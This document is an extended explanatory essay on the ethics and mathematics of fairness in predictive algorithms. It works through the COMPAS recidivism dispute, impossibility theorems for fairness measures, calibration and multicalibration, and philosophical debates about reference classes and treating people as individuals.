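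This reply is right about many of the failures described here, especially where everyone agrees on what the measure should capture. It also fits the history, since psychologists and political scientists developed most of the tests. It is weaker when people disagree about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish arguments about how to measure an agreed idea from arguments between rival ideas, which they regard as arguments about values. They also call an accurate measure invalid if people use it harmfully, because it lacks consequential validity. One could instead call the measure valid and object to its use. The wheelchair user's standing height may be correct, so it seems clearer to say that the kitchen designer needed a different measurement.

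The health program contains a disagreement of this kind. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, which lets them predict sickness instead of estimating the effect of extra care. But a nurse's calls might comfort a patient with six chronic conditions without keeping them out of hospital, while a patient with three conditions might avoid a hospital stay because of the calls. A randomized trial could estimate how much each kind of patient gains. If the program has room for only one of them, the hospital still has to decide whether the program is meant to help the worst-off patients or to prevent as many hospital stays as possible, and the two aims require different labels.

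## Fairness measures that cannot all be met

Even when everyone accepts the label, a model can be fair by one reasonable way of counting its mistakes and unfair by another. The best-known case is the 2016 dispute over COMPAS between ProPublica and the tool's maker, Northpointe.

### What each side counted

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and checked court and jail records for new arrests within two years. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated everyone with a higher score as flagged.

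| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Not arrested again, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared people with the same outcome and found that COMPAS's errors favoured white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

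Northpointe compared people with the same rating. In ProPublica's own table, flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Flores and colleagues, who also defended the tool, checked each score separately and found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In ProPublica's figures, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, which is the opposite of what this measure would show if the tool were biased against them.

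According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data set, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Critics also objected that flagging people who scored 5 set the cutoff too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large differences in error rates remain with a cutoff of 7.

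The two sides relied on different measures of fairness. *Predictive parity* holds when the share of flagged people who have the outcome, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group. *Calibration within groups* holds when, in each group, a share *x* of the people given a score of *x* have the outcome. *Equalized odds* holds when each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity and Flores and colleagues to calibration, while ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated equalized odds.

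A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a program flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the flagged people all have a score of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, a flag is right 90% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. COMPAS is calibrated only in a weaker sense. Flores and colleagues showed that a given score goes with about the same rate of reoffending in both groups, but a 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

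### Deriving the conflict

COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova shows this with an equation that one can derive by counting. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the number with the outcome is *pN*. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. If the PPV is 0.8, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

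FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The invented groups of 100 students from the start of this reference illustrate the result. Both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, so the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for each. Group A's base rate is 50%, so its first factor is 1 and its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Group B's base rate is 20%, so its first factor is 0.25 and its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

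Without a better model, the university could remove this difference only by creating another. If it flagged 12 more students in B who will finish, B's false positive rate would rise to 20%, but only 16 of the 32 flags in B would then be correct. If it lowered A's false positive rate to 5% and kept the flags equally reliable, the equation gives a false negative rate of 80% in A, so the program would miss 40 of the 50 students there who will leave.

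The base rates also account for most of the difference ProPublica found. If COMPAS's PPV and false negative rate for white defendants had equaled those for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

The conflict disappears if the model predicts perfectly or if the base rates are equal, since all three factors can then be the same in both groups. A less familiar exception arises when no flag is ever wrong, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups even though the model misses people. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) gives an example with one group of three people and another of four. Two people in each group have the outcome, so the base rates are 2/3 and 1/2. The model flags one of those two in each group and nobody else, so every flag is right and the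 false negative rate is 1/2 in both groups.

Chouldechova's result concerns flags at a particular threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves, which does not depend on a threshold. Instead of equal error rates, they require that the average score among people with the outcome be the same in each group, and likewise among people without it. They show that these two conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

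A few lines of algebra show why. Let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome and *b* the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, and therefore *p* × (1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If *a* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *b*/(1 − *a*) in both groups, so the base rates are the same. If *a* is 1, then *b* must be 0, and prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The same limits apply to a judge who estimates risks unaided, because the proof does not depend on the use of a computer.

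How much unfairness has to remain depends on how accurate the scores are. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up two departures from fairness, miscalibration within groups and differences between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome, giving more weight where both groups are well represented. For yes/no outcomes, the sum equals the mean squared error of the scores times a number that reflects how much the mix of groups differs between people with the outcome and people without it.

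In the student example, group A makes up 71% of the students who leave and 38% of those who stay, a difference of 0.33. Suppose flagged students get a score of 0.80 and the others 0.11, which are the overall frequencies in the table. The mean squared error is then 0.118, and the sum is 0.118 × 0.33, or 0.039. About 0.016 of this comes from the unequal false positive rates. The other 0.023 comes from the low scores, because 20% of unflagged students in A leave, compared with only 5% in B.

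Developers who adjust the scores without making them more accurate can only shift this total from one kind of unfairness to the other, whereas halving the squared error would halve the total. Better prediction therefore eases the conflict, which gives the technical thesis some support. However, the total is an incomplete measure, because unfairness to one group can cancel unfairness to the other.

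Fairness measures other than these three have similar problems. Statistical parity, for example, requires a program to flag the same share of each group. When base rates differ, even a program that predicted everyone's future correctly would violate it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of measures to every finite checklist.

### The missing premise

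These theorems prove that certain numbers cannot all be equal. They show that fair prediction is impossible only if fairness requires all of those numbers to be equal, which is a moral claim. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one measure over another, and some scholars deny that any statistic of this kind measures fairness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because it fits both sides. ProPublica considered defendants alike if they behaved the same way afterwards, while Northpointe considered them alike if they had the same score. Each side can also describe people with a grievance. If a score of 0.6 means a higher risk in one group than in another, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. If the false positive rates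 differ, people who would not have reoffended face a greater risk of detention in one group than in the other.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require most of these measures, so that failing to meet them all need not be unfair. Hedden imagines giving each person a weighted coin at random and then sending people at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label that states its true chance of landing heads. A program has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

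1. If a perfectly fair program can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.
2. The coin program is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact and ignores the rooms, and no other program could be expected to predict as well.
3. The coin program can violate every statistical measure under discussion except calibration within groups.
4. So fairness requires none of these measures, except perhaps calibration.

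To support the third premise, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
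| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal here, so the impossibility theorems do not apply. A program could meet every measure in the table by giving everyone a score of 0.5 and predicting heads for all, but it would be correct for 20 of the 40 people instead of 28. The error rates differ because most of the coins in room A strongly favor heads or tails, while those in room B are all nearly even.

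Hedden argues that one could attach prizes to the predictions without making anything in the example unfair to either room. He is replying to the objection that the program seems fair only because nothing depends on its predictions.

The coin example shows that this program cannot violate calibration, but it does not show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden keeps calibration because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. But calibration can conflict with the demand to ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A have a 0.1 chance of landing heads and those in room B a 0.3 chance. Then only a program that uses the room can be calibrated, and Hedden would be inclined to allow this.

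On Hedden's view, if unequal errors come from an unjust society, the best remedy may be to leave the predictions alone and change something else. Hedden compares this to a city's rush-hour driving charge that takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city could exempt poor drivers, but it could also keep the charge and reduce their income tax.

### People are not coins

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and influence how people live, but holds that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to the reply that the example differs in kind from the problems equalized odds is meant for. The coin program uses each person's objective chance, which nobody has ever known for a defendant.

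This difference matters because no further inquiry could help anyone in room B. Suppose instead that both rooms contain the same mix of coins, 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, but the labels in room B are smudged. The best the program can do there is give everyone 0.5, which is calibrated. A person with a 0.125 coin now gets a score of 0.5 in room B and 0.125 in room A. Whoever printed the labels may owe the people in room B an explanation, even though calibration within groups holds. An inspector who compared the error rates would notice the problem.

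According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so someone in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan has trouble showing it. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

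Hedden could accept both points and reply that the unfairness lies in society, or in the failure to collect better evidence, and not in the algorithm. That reply protects the argument but makes its conclusion less useful, because a court deciding whether to buy a risk tool is responsible for the evidence the tool uses as well as for how it calculates risk.

### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Hedden allows that a violated measure may be *evidence* of unfairness, and Hellman defends a similar view. Hellman thinks fairness requires weighing wrongful detentions against missed crimes in the same way for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, someone may have weighed these errors differently for each group. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

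Hellman does not consider an unequal ratio unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rates. Hedden's coins show that the ratio can differ even when the base rates are equal. It is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the program uses the same threshold in both rooms. An auditor who finds unequal ratios should therefore also examine the thresholds. In the COMPAS analysis, the threshold was the same for both races, and people with the same score had about the same risk. The ratios are therefore weak evidence that anyone cared less about mistakes that harmed Black defendants.

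Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each of the groups that an algorithm scores. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. This places the fault with people and institutions, since a program cannot care about anyone. It also makes the fault harder to detect, because a court that cared less about one group could still have equal ratios if differences in the base rates happened to mask the effect.

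Equal concern may even require unequal thresholds. If a wrongful detention does as much harm as a missed crime in one group and twice as much in another, the earlier formula gives thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3. Long argues that fairness requires taking such differences into account. A court would then detain someone from the first group with a risk of 0.6 and release someone from the second with the same risk, which people who favour a single threshold consider unfair.

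Eva ignores the errors and looks only at averages. His measure, *base-rate tracking*, requires the difference between average score and base rate to be the same in every group. If 30% of the borrowers in each of two groups default, a program that gives one group an average score of 0.30 and the other 0.40 is unfair by this measure. Eva also thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

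Every calibrated program satisfies base-rate tracking, but so do some bad ones, because averages can hide how a program scores individuals. Nielsen and Stewart describe two groups that each contain one person with the outcome and one without. In the first group, the person with the outcome scores 3/4 and the other scores 2/3. In the second group, these scores are reversed, so the program ranks the wrong person higher. The program still satisfies base-rate tracking because the average scores and the base rates are the same in both groups.

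Base-rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds. In the notation of the proof above, the difference between a group's average score and its base rate is *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, this difference is the same for both groups only when *a* − *b* = 1, which again means perfect prediction. Some people also reject Eva's intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Schauer's observation that airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and that people see this equal treatment as fair.

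### When a high score brings help

Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates affect penalties when people with high scores are punished more harshly. If a court jailed every defendant with a high score for a year and released everyone else, a group's average time in jail would be a year multiplied by the share of its members with high scores. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, ProPublica's figures give an average of 5.4 months in jail for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants.

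As with the early warnings for students, the verdict changes if flagged people get help, such as drug treatment or job training, instead of jail. The 45% of Black non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged would then get help they did not need to stay out of trouble, which hardly wrongs them. The people who needed help and did not get it would have a complaint, and they include 48% of white reoffenders but only 28% of Black reoffenders.

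Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose the general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit, whichever socially important group they belong to. Applying the principle requires specifying what justifies unequal treatment and what the benefit is, and different answers lead to different fairness measures.

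In one of their examples, a city pays families to keep children in school. On their assumptions, the payment is the benefit, and it is justified by the fact that the child would otherwise drop out. Fairness then requires equalized odds, meaning that children who would drop out should have the same chance of a payment whatever their race, and so should children who would stay. In another example, a company offers amateurs a chance to drive in a Formula 1 race, but accepts only those it predicts will be safe enough. Here the outcome of the race benefits or harms the drivers, and the company's decision justifies a difference between them. Fairness then requires predictive parity, meaning that accepted drivers should be equally likely to be safe whichever group they belong to.

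Loi and colleagues admit that the principle has an awkward result in the school case. Suppose that 50 of 100 children in group A and 20 of 100 in group B would drop out, and that the program has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. Of the children who receive money, 80% would have dropped out in A (40 of 50) but only 50% in B (16 of 32), so half the payments in B would go to children who would have stayed anyway. Loi and colleagues accept this because every choice between the two measures is counterintuitive in some cases. They also expect many decisions to fit neither pattern. A loan may be an example because its benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. It helps a borrower who repays but can ruin one who defaults.

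### Attempts to soften the conflict

If the measures conflict because the two groups have unequal base rates, one remedy is to match people from each group who differ only in the trait at issue, such as race. Beigang proposes this and checks predictive parity and equalized odds among the matched pairs.

In an invented example, a program flags everyone with a criminal record. In group A, 75 of 100 people have a record, compared with 25 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of people with a record reoffend, as do 20% of people without one.

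| | Group A | Group B | Matched people from either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a record | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Without a record | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% | 25% |

Every measure is met among the matched people because matching has made the base rates equal. But the comparison leaves out the 50 people in A with a record and the 50 in B without one who made the groups differ. Leaving them out may be reasonable if people in A have more records only because they commit more crimes. But if the police watch A more closely, matching has removed what a critic would want to examine. Matching also assumes that one can separate race from the traits that go with it, which some philosophers deny.

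Nielsen and Stewart keep equalized odds and weaken calibration instead. Their condition, called *Spanning*, requires each group's base rate to lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. A program would violate Spanning if it gave everyone in a group a score above 0.5 when only a quarter of them had the outcome, because it would clearly be overestimating that group's risk.

Spanning and equalized odds can both hold when base rates differ. Suppose the program in the school example gives a score of 0.8 to each child it selects and 0.1 to the rest. Spanning holds because the base rates of 50% and 20% both lie between 0.1 and 0.8, and equalized odds holds because the error rates are 20% in both groups. But a child with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of dropping out in A and a 50% chance in B. Anyone who values calibration because it makes scores mean the same in each group will therefore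 find spanning inadequate.

Nielsen and Stewart do not present Spanning as enough for fairness. They consider the objection that it is too easy to satisfy, since a developer could give one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that this would usually make the error rates unequal, because a developer who does not know who has the outcome cannot assign extreme scores and be sure that the rates will stay equal.

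### More than one way to divide people

The comparison so far has been between two groups, but people belong to many groups at once. ProPublica found that 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. A high-risk rating was therefore much less reliable for women than for men, even though Northpointe could defend it as about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

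Correcting a bias between the sexes can make it impossible to correct the same bias between races. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, demonstrates this with three people: a Black man and a Black woman who have the outcome, and a white man who does not. An imperfect program that is calibrated for men and for women has to give both men a score of 0.5 and the woman a score of 1. The white man then has a score of 0.5 but does not have the outcome, so the program is not calibrated by race. Only a perfect program can be calibrated by both sex and race in this population. The example includes a group in which everyone has the outcome, but Stewart gives another, with six people and three divisions, in which no group is so extreme. In other populations an imperfect program can be calibrated by both race and sex, but developers usually cannot tell in advance whether this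 is possible in theirs.

A program can also be calibrated for each race and each sex but miscalibrated for combinations of the two. The next table shows only the people with a score of 2/3 in one of Stewart's examples, with his numbers multiplied by 100.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 200 have the outcome | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| White | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 300 |
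| Total | 200 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 400 of 600 |

Every total matches the score, but the program underestimates Black women and white men and overestimates the others. A US court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court told them they could claim discrimination by race or by sex, but not by a combination of the two.

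Calibration for all four combinations of race and sex would guarantee calibration for each race and each sex. Checking the smaller groups therefore seems sensible, although estimates become less certain as groups shrink, and one can always divide people further. Stewart proves that only a perfect program is calibrated for every possible grouping, because a group can consist of a single person, whose outcome rate is either 0 or 1. This also raises the question of what a calibrated score means for an individual.

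Someone therefore has to choose which groupings to check, and Stewart doubts that anyone can settle the list in advance. In an example he takes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, people who wear size 8 shoes are not normally a group that matters, but they could become one if shoes of that size were very hard to find.

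## Judging one person by statistics about many

A court cannot measure a rate of reoffending for one person who has not yet had the chance to reoffend. It has to use the rate among other people who resemble that person, and any two people are alike in some ways and different in others.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives an example with eight groups of equal size. Everyone scores 8 out of 10, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how many people in each group actually have that outcome.

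| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. The rate is 80% among white people, 80% among 20-year-olds, 67.5% among women, 65% among white women and 70% among white women of her age. She belongs to all these groups, and the statistics do not determine which rate to use for her. This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose statistics someone uses to assign a probability to one of its members.

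An old answer is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics, which here gives 70%. But one more fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the figure again, and each added fact leaves fewer people to count. A rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points in a group of 100 people and 14.5 points in a group of ten.

Often nobody has figures for the combination at all. If a court knew only the rates by race and by sex in Hu's example, the rate for white women could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. (Below 60%, more than 100% of white men would need to have the outcome, and above 75%, more than 100% of Black men would.)

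The philosopher Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what Emily's probability really is, since it seems to change with the group she is placed in. Hájek thinks this problem disappears if every probability is a probability *given* something. Emily's probability is 67.5% given that she is a woman and 80% given that she is white. These figures don't conflict, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The epistemological problem is which figure to use when making a decision about her, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

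### What a calibrated score tells a judge

Hedden and others value calibration within groups because it seems to make a score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu argues that it does not:

1. Calibration is supposed to matter for fairness because it makes a given score mean the same for everyone.
2. Every person belongs to many groups, and a program can be calibrated for some of them but not for others.
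3. So a score means the same for everyone only if the program is calibrated in all of these groups.
4. Only a perfect predictor could be.
5. So calibration within a few chosen groups, such as races, does not make a score mean the same for everyone.

The program in the table is calibrated by race and age but not by sex, because 92.5% of the men have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. If Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man, also has an 8, his score means the same as Emily's when a judge considers race, but not when the judge considers sex.

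The first premise describes what many defenders of calibration have written, but calibration also has a more modest use. If a program is calibrated by race, a judge who knows a person's score learns nothing more about the risk from knowing only the person's race as well. Hu replies that an assurance about averages is "cold comfort" to the individual. That is true for Emily, but a court that sets one rule for thousands of people has a different interest. If it detained everyone with an 8, the women it detained would pose a much lower risk than the men, and a calibration check by sex would reveal this. Hu allows that calibration might still be useful as this kind of diagnostic.

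Stewart's examples already confirm the second premise. It is hard to see in simple cases such as Hedden's coins, because the only thing that matters about a person there is the label on their coin.

The third premise is stronger than necessary, because it would be enough for the program to be calibrated in the right reference class for each person. Hu answers that anyone who could identify those classes could look up the rates directly and would not need calibration. This overlooks the possibility that developers identify the classes and judges rely on their work, as shoppers rely on an inspected scale. But the developers would still have to find the right class for each person, and race is very unlikely to be the right one for everyone.

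The fourth premise is true if every possible grouping counts, as Stewart proved. But the group that Hu uses to support it contains only the people about whom the program was wrong, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, show why this matters with the example of a weather forecast made a year ahead. The forecast gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The forecast did fail for those days, but a year earlier nobody could have told them apart from the rainy ones.

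If groups can be defined by hindsight, a program can pass only by predicting every outcome correctly. When groups must be defined by facts known beforehand, it can pass by giving each combination of facts its true rate, even when that rate is 70%. This is still very hard to do, and a fact that nobody recorded might divide people further. So a weaker version of Hu's conclusion holds: what a score means for one person depends on which facts the program uses and which groups someone has checked.

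### Correcting scores group by group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' own concern was a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average rate of repayment, it is calibrated, but it hurts the members who would repay. Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once. Developers choose a collection of groups and a tolerance α. For every group S in the collection and every score *v*, the program must satisfy

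|*v* − P(Y = 1 | score = *v*, person in S)| ≤ α,

apart from sets of people too small to measure. In words, among members of S with the same score, the rate of the outcome must be within α of that score.

The basic algorithm starts with any set of scores. It searches the collection for a group in which members with a given score have an observed rate too far from that score, changes their scores to the observed rate, and searches again. Each correction reduces the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

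Suppose the developers apply this to Hu's example, with a tolerance of one percentage point, and check the two races, the two ages and the two sexes.

| | Emily's score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| After correcting by sex | 0.675 | 0.1444 |
| After correcting by race | 0.65 | 0.1438 |
| After correcting by age | 0.70 | 0.1375 |

At first, only the check by sex fails, so the women's scores are lowered to 0.675 and the men's are raised to 0.925. The check by race then fails, because calibration compares people with the same score, and the white people with a score of 0.675 are all women, whose rate is 65%. After the correction by race, the 20-year-olds with a score of 0.65 are all white women, whose rate is 70%. The last step gives each of the eight groups its own rate. The correction by race made the scores slightly more accurate overall, but moved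 Emily's score further from 0.70.

With a tolerance of five points, the algorithm would have stopped after the first correction. Emily would have kept 0.675, and so would the 20-year-old Black women, whose rate is only 60%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, measured by squared error, and that the number of examples needed grows only slowly with the number of groups. They also point out that it does not address unfair data. If arrest records misrepresent crime, a multicalibrated program's predictions will match the misleading records in more groups.

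Computing time is another limit. A group can require, exclude or ignore each trait, so 20 yes/no traits define 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers therefore search only a class of groups specified in advance. Meta nonetheless uses a version of the technique, described in *MCGrad* (2025), on hundreds of models. In live tests, it outperformed a simpler standard method of calibration on 24 of 27 models. Meta's engineers have to list the features that define the groups, but not the groups themselves. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration can miss groups that nobody chose, and proposes looking for groups that the model has implicitly learned to distinguish.

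### What the theorem settles

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) claim that such methods solve one form of the philosophical problem. They consider a hospital with two models that are both accurate on average in every group anyone has checked, but make very different predictions about many patients. The hospital would seem to have no reason to prefer either model.

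The proposed solution is to test both models on the patients they disagree about. The hospital takes all the patients for whom the models' predictions differ substantially and divides them into two groups, according to which model predicts the higher risk. Suppose that in the group where the first model's predictions are higher, the models predict average readmission rates of 60% and 30%. If 35% of these patients return to hospital, the first model is 25 points too high. If 45% return, both models are off by 15 points. No readmission rate could match both predictions, so the hospital can correct at least one of the models and then repeat the comparison.

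Each round reduces the squared error of at least one model, so the number of rounds is limited. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the two models end up within five points of each other for at least 95% of people. This takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

This answers the fear that large-scale prediction must be arbitrary. It also means that more data can break some of the ties between equally accurate models described earlier. But agreement between models doesn't make them right about Emily. Two models that gave everyone in Hu's table a score of 0.80 would agree completely, and the procedure would leave both unchanged. Also, in a population of a million, the remaining 5% is 50,000 people.

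With enough data, the theorem therefore resolves the problem for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't resolve Hájek's epistemological problem for a single person, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. Developers still have to choose which facts to record, which groups to check, and the minimum size of those groups. If they check only groups that make up at least 1% of 10,000 students, a group of 60 has no guarantee. According to Höltgen and Williamson's *On the Richness of Calibration* (2023), any calibration score depends on three choices about grouping and a fourth about how to combine the groups' errors.

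### The demand to be treated as an individual

Even if everyone accepted the 70% figure, Emily might object that a rate among other people should not decide what happens to her. *Differences that make a difference* describes a similar complaint from an ambitious young woman who objects to being judged by her group. An employer hesitates to hire her because women more often leave jobs to raise children, although she has never considered doing so.

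The demand to judge a person without relying on statistics about others is impossible to meet if taken literally. Schauer, a legal scholar who defends generalization, argues that evidence that seems to be about one individual also depends on statistics. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example that calling someone "sweetie" suggests the two people are a couple, but only because people who use the word usually are. A good reference is evidence about an applicant only if people with good references tend to do well. An airline that retires every pilot at a fixed age will ground some who are still fit. A medical test would also misjudge some pilots, and doctors trust it because of how it performed on other people.

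Schauer's argument shows that generalizing is not wrong in itself, but leaves open whether some generalizations wrong the people they cover. Liu and Liang defend the idea that respect for individuality can explain why some do. There are two other accounts of what respect for individuality could reasonably demand.

Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating people as individuals means judging them on the right kind and amount of evidence. The employer fails to do this if it relies on the applicant's sex when it could easily have looked at her career. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the demand on autonomy instead, but agrees that it does not require giving up generalization. According to *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, it requires taking "due account" of what a person's self-defining choices reveal. Someone who has spent ten years building a career has shown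 something about her plans, and an employer who ignores this does not treat her as the author of her own life. Eidelson argues that, on this view, inferences from race need not be disrespectful.

Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts can conflict. Suppose an insurer estimates a man's risk of an inherited disease from his ethnic group, although his file contains a blood test that rules the disease out. The insurer fails Lippert-Rasmussen's test because it ignored better evidence, but it does not clearly fail Eidelson's, which concerns people's choices, since the man did not choose his genes.

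Each account also leaves developers with a hard question. Gathering more evidence costs money and reduces privacy. For example, a college could learn more about each of its students by reading their private messages. Eidelson's account requires someone to decide which choices define a person. A student who left school at 16 to support a family made a choice, but it may not reveal much about what she wanted.

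### Can a well-supported belief be wrong?

The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants were Black, and few of the members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so the woman had used the wrong reference class. She would have avoided the mistake if she had attended more carefully to the evidence.

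The case is harder if the attendants don't wear uniforms. Suppose the club has 40 Black attendants and two Black members present, all wearing similar suits. About 95% of the Black people there are then attendants, and a probability that high is enough for most everyday beliefs.

Some philosophers hold that statistical evidence is not enough here. Their view, called *moral encroachment*, is that a belief needs more evidence when being wrong would do more moral harm. Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, so Franklin would have a complaint even if the woman had kept her assumption to herself. Bolinger is concerned with *accepting* a claim, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. On this account, the woman could be 95% confident that Franklin was an attendant and still not be entitled to act as if he were.

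The main objection is that the moral harm of a mistake has no bearing on whether a belief is true. A probability of 95% supports the belief equally well whether a mistake would be insulting or harmless. The harm is a reason to act differently, and the threshold formula used earlier already allows for it. If taking a member for an attendant is 30 times as bad as the reverse mistake, the woman needs a probability above 30/31, or about 97%, before she asks for her coat. At 95% she should not ask, and this follows without any change to the rules for belief. Gardiner adds that many of the beliefs that trouble defenders of moral encroachment already fail ordinary standards of evidence.

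The objection works well against the version about acceptance, though the two may differ only in wording. It works less well against Basu's claim, because a threshold for action does not explain what is wrong with a belief that nobody acts on. People do mind what their friends silently think of them, but it is less clear that they have a legitimate complaint against a stranger who has weighed the evidence correctly.

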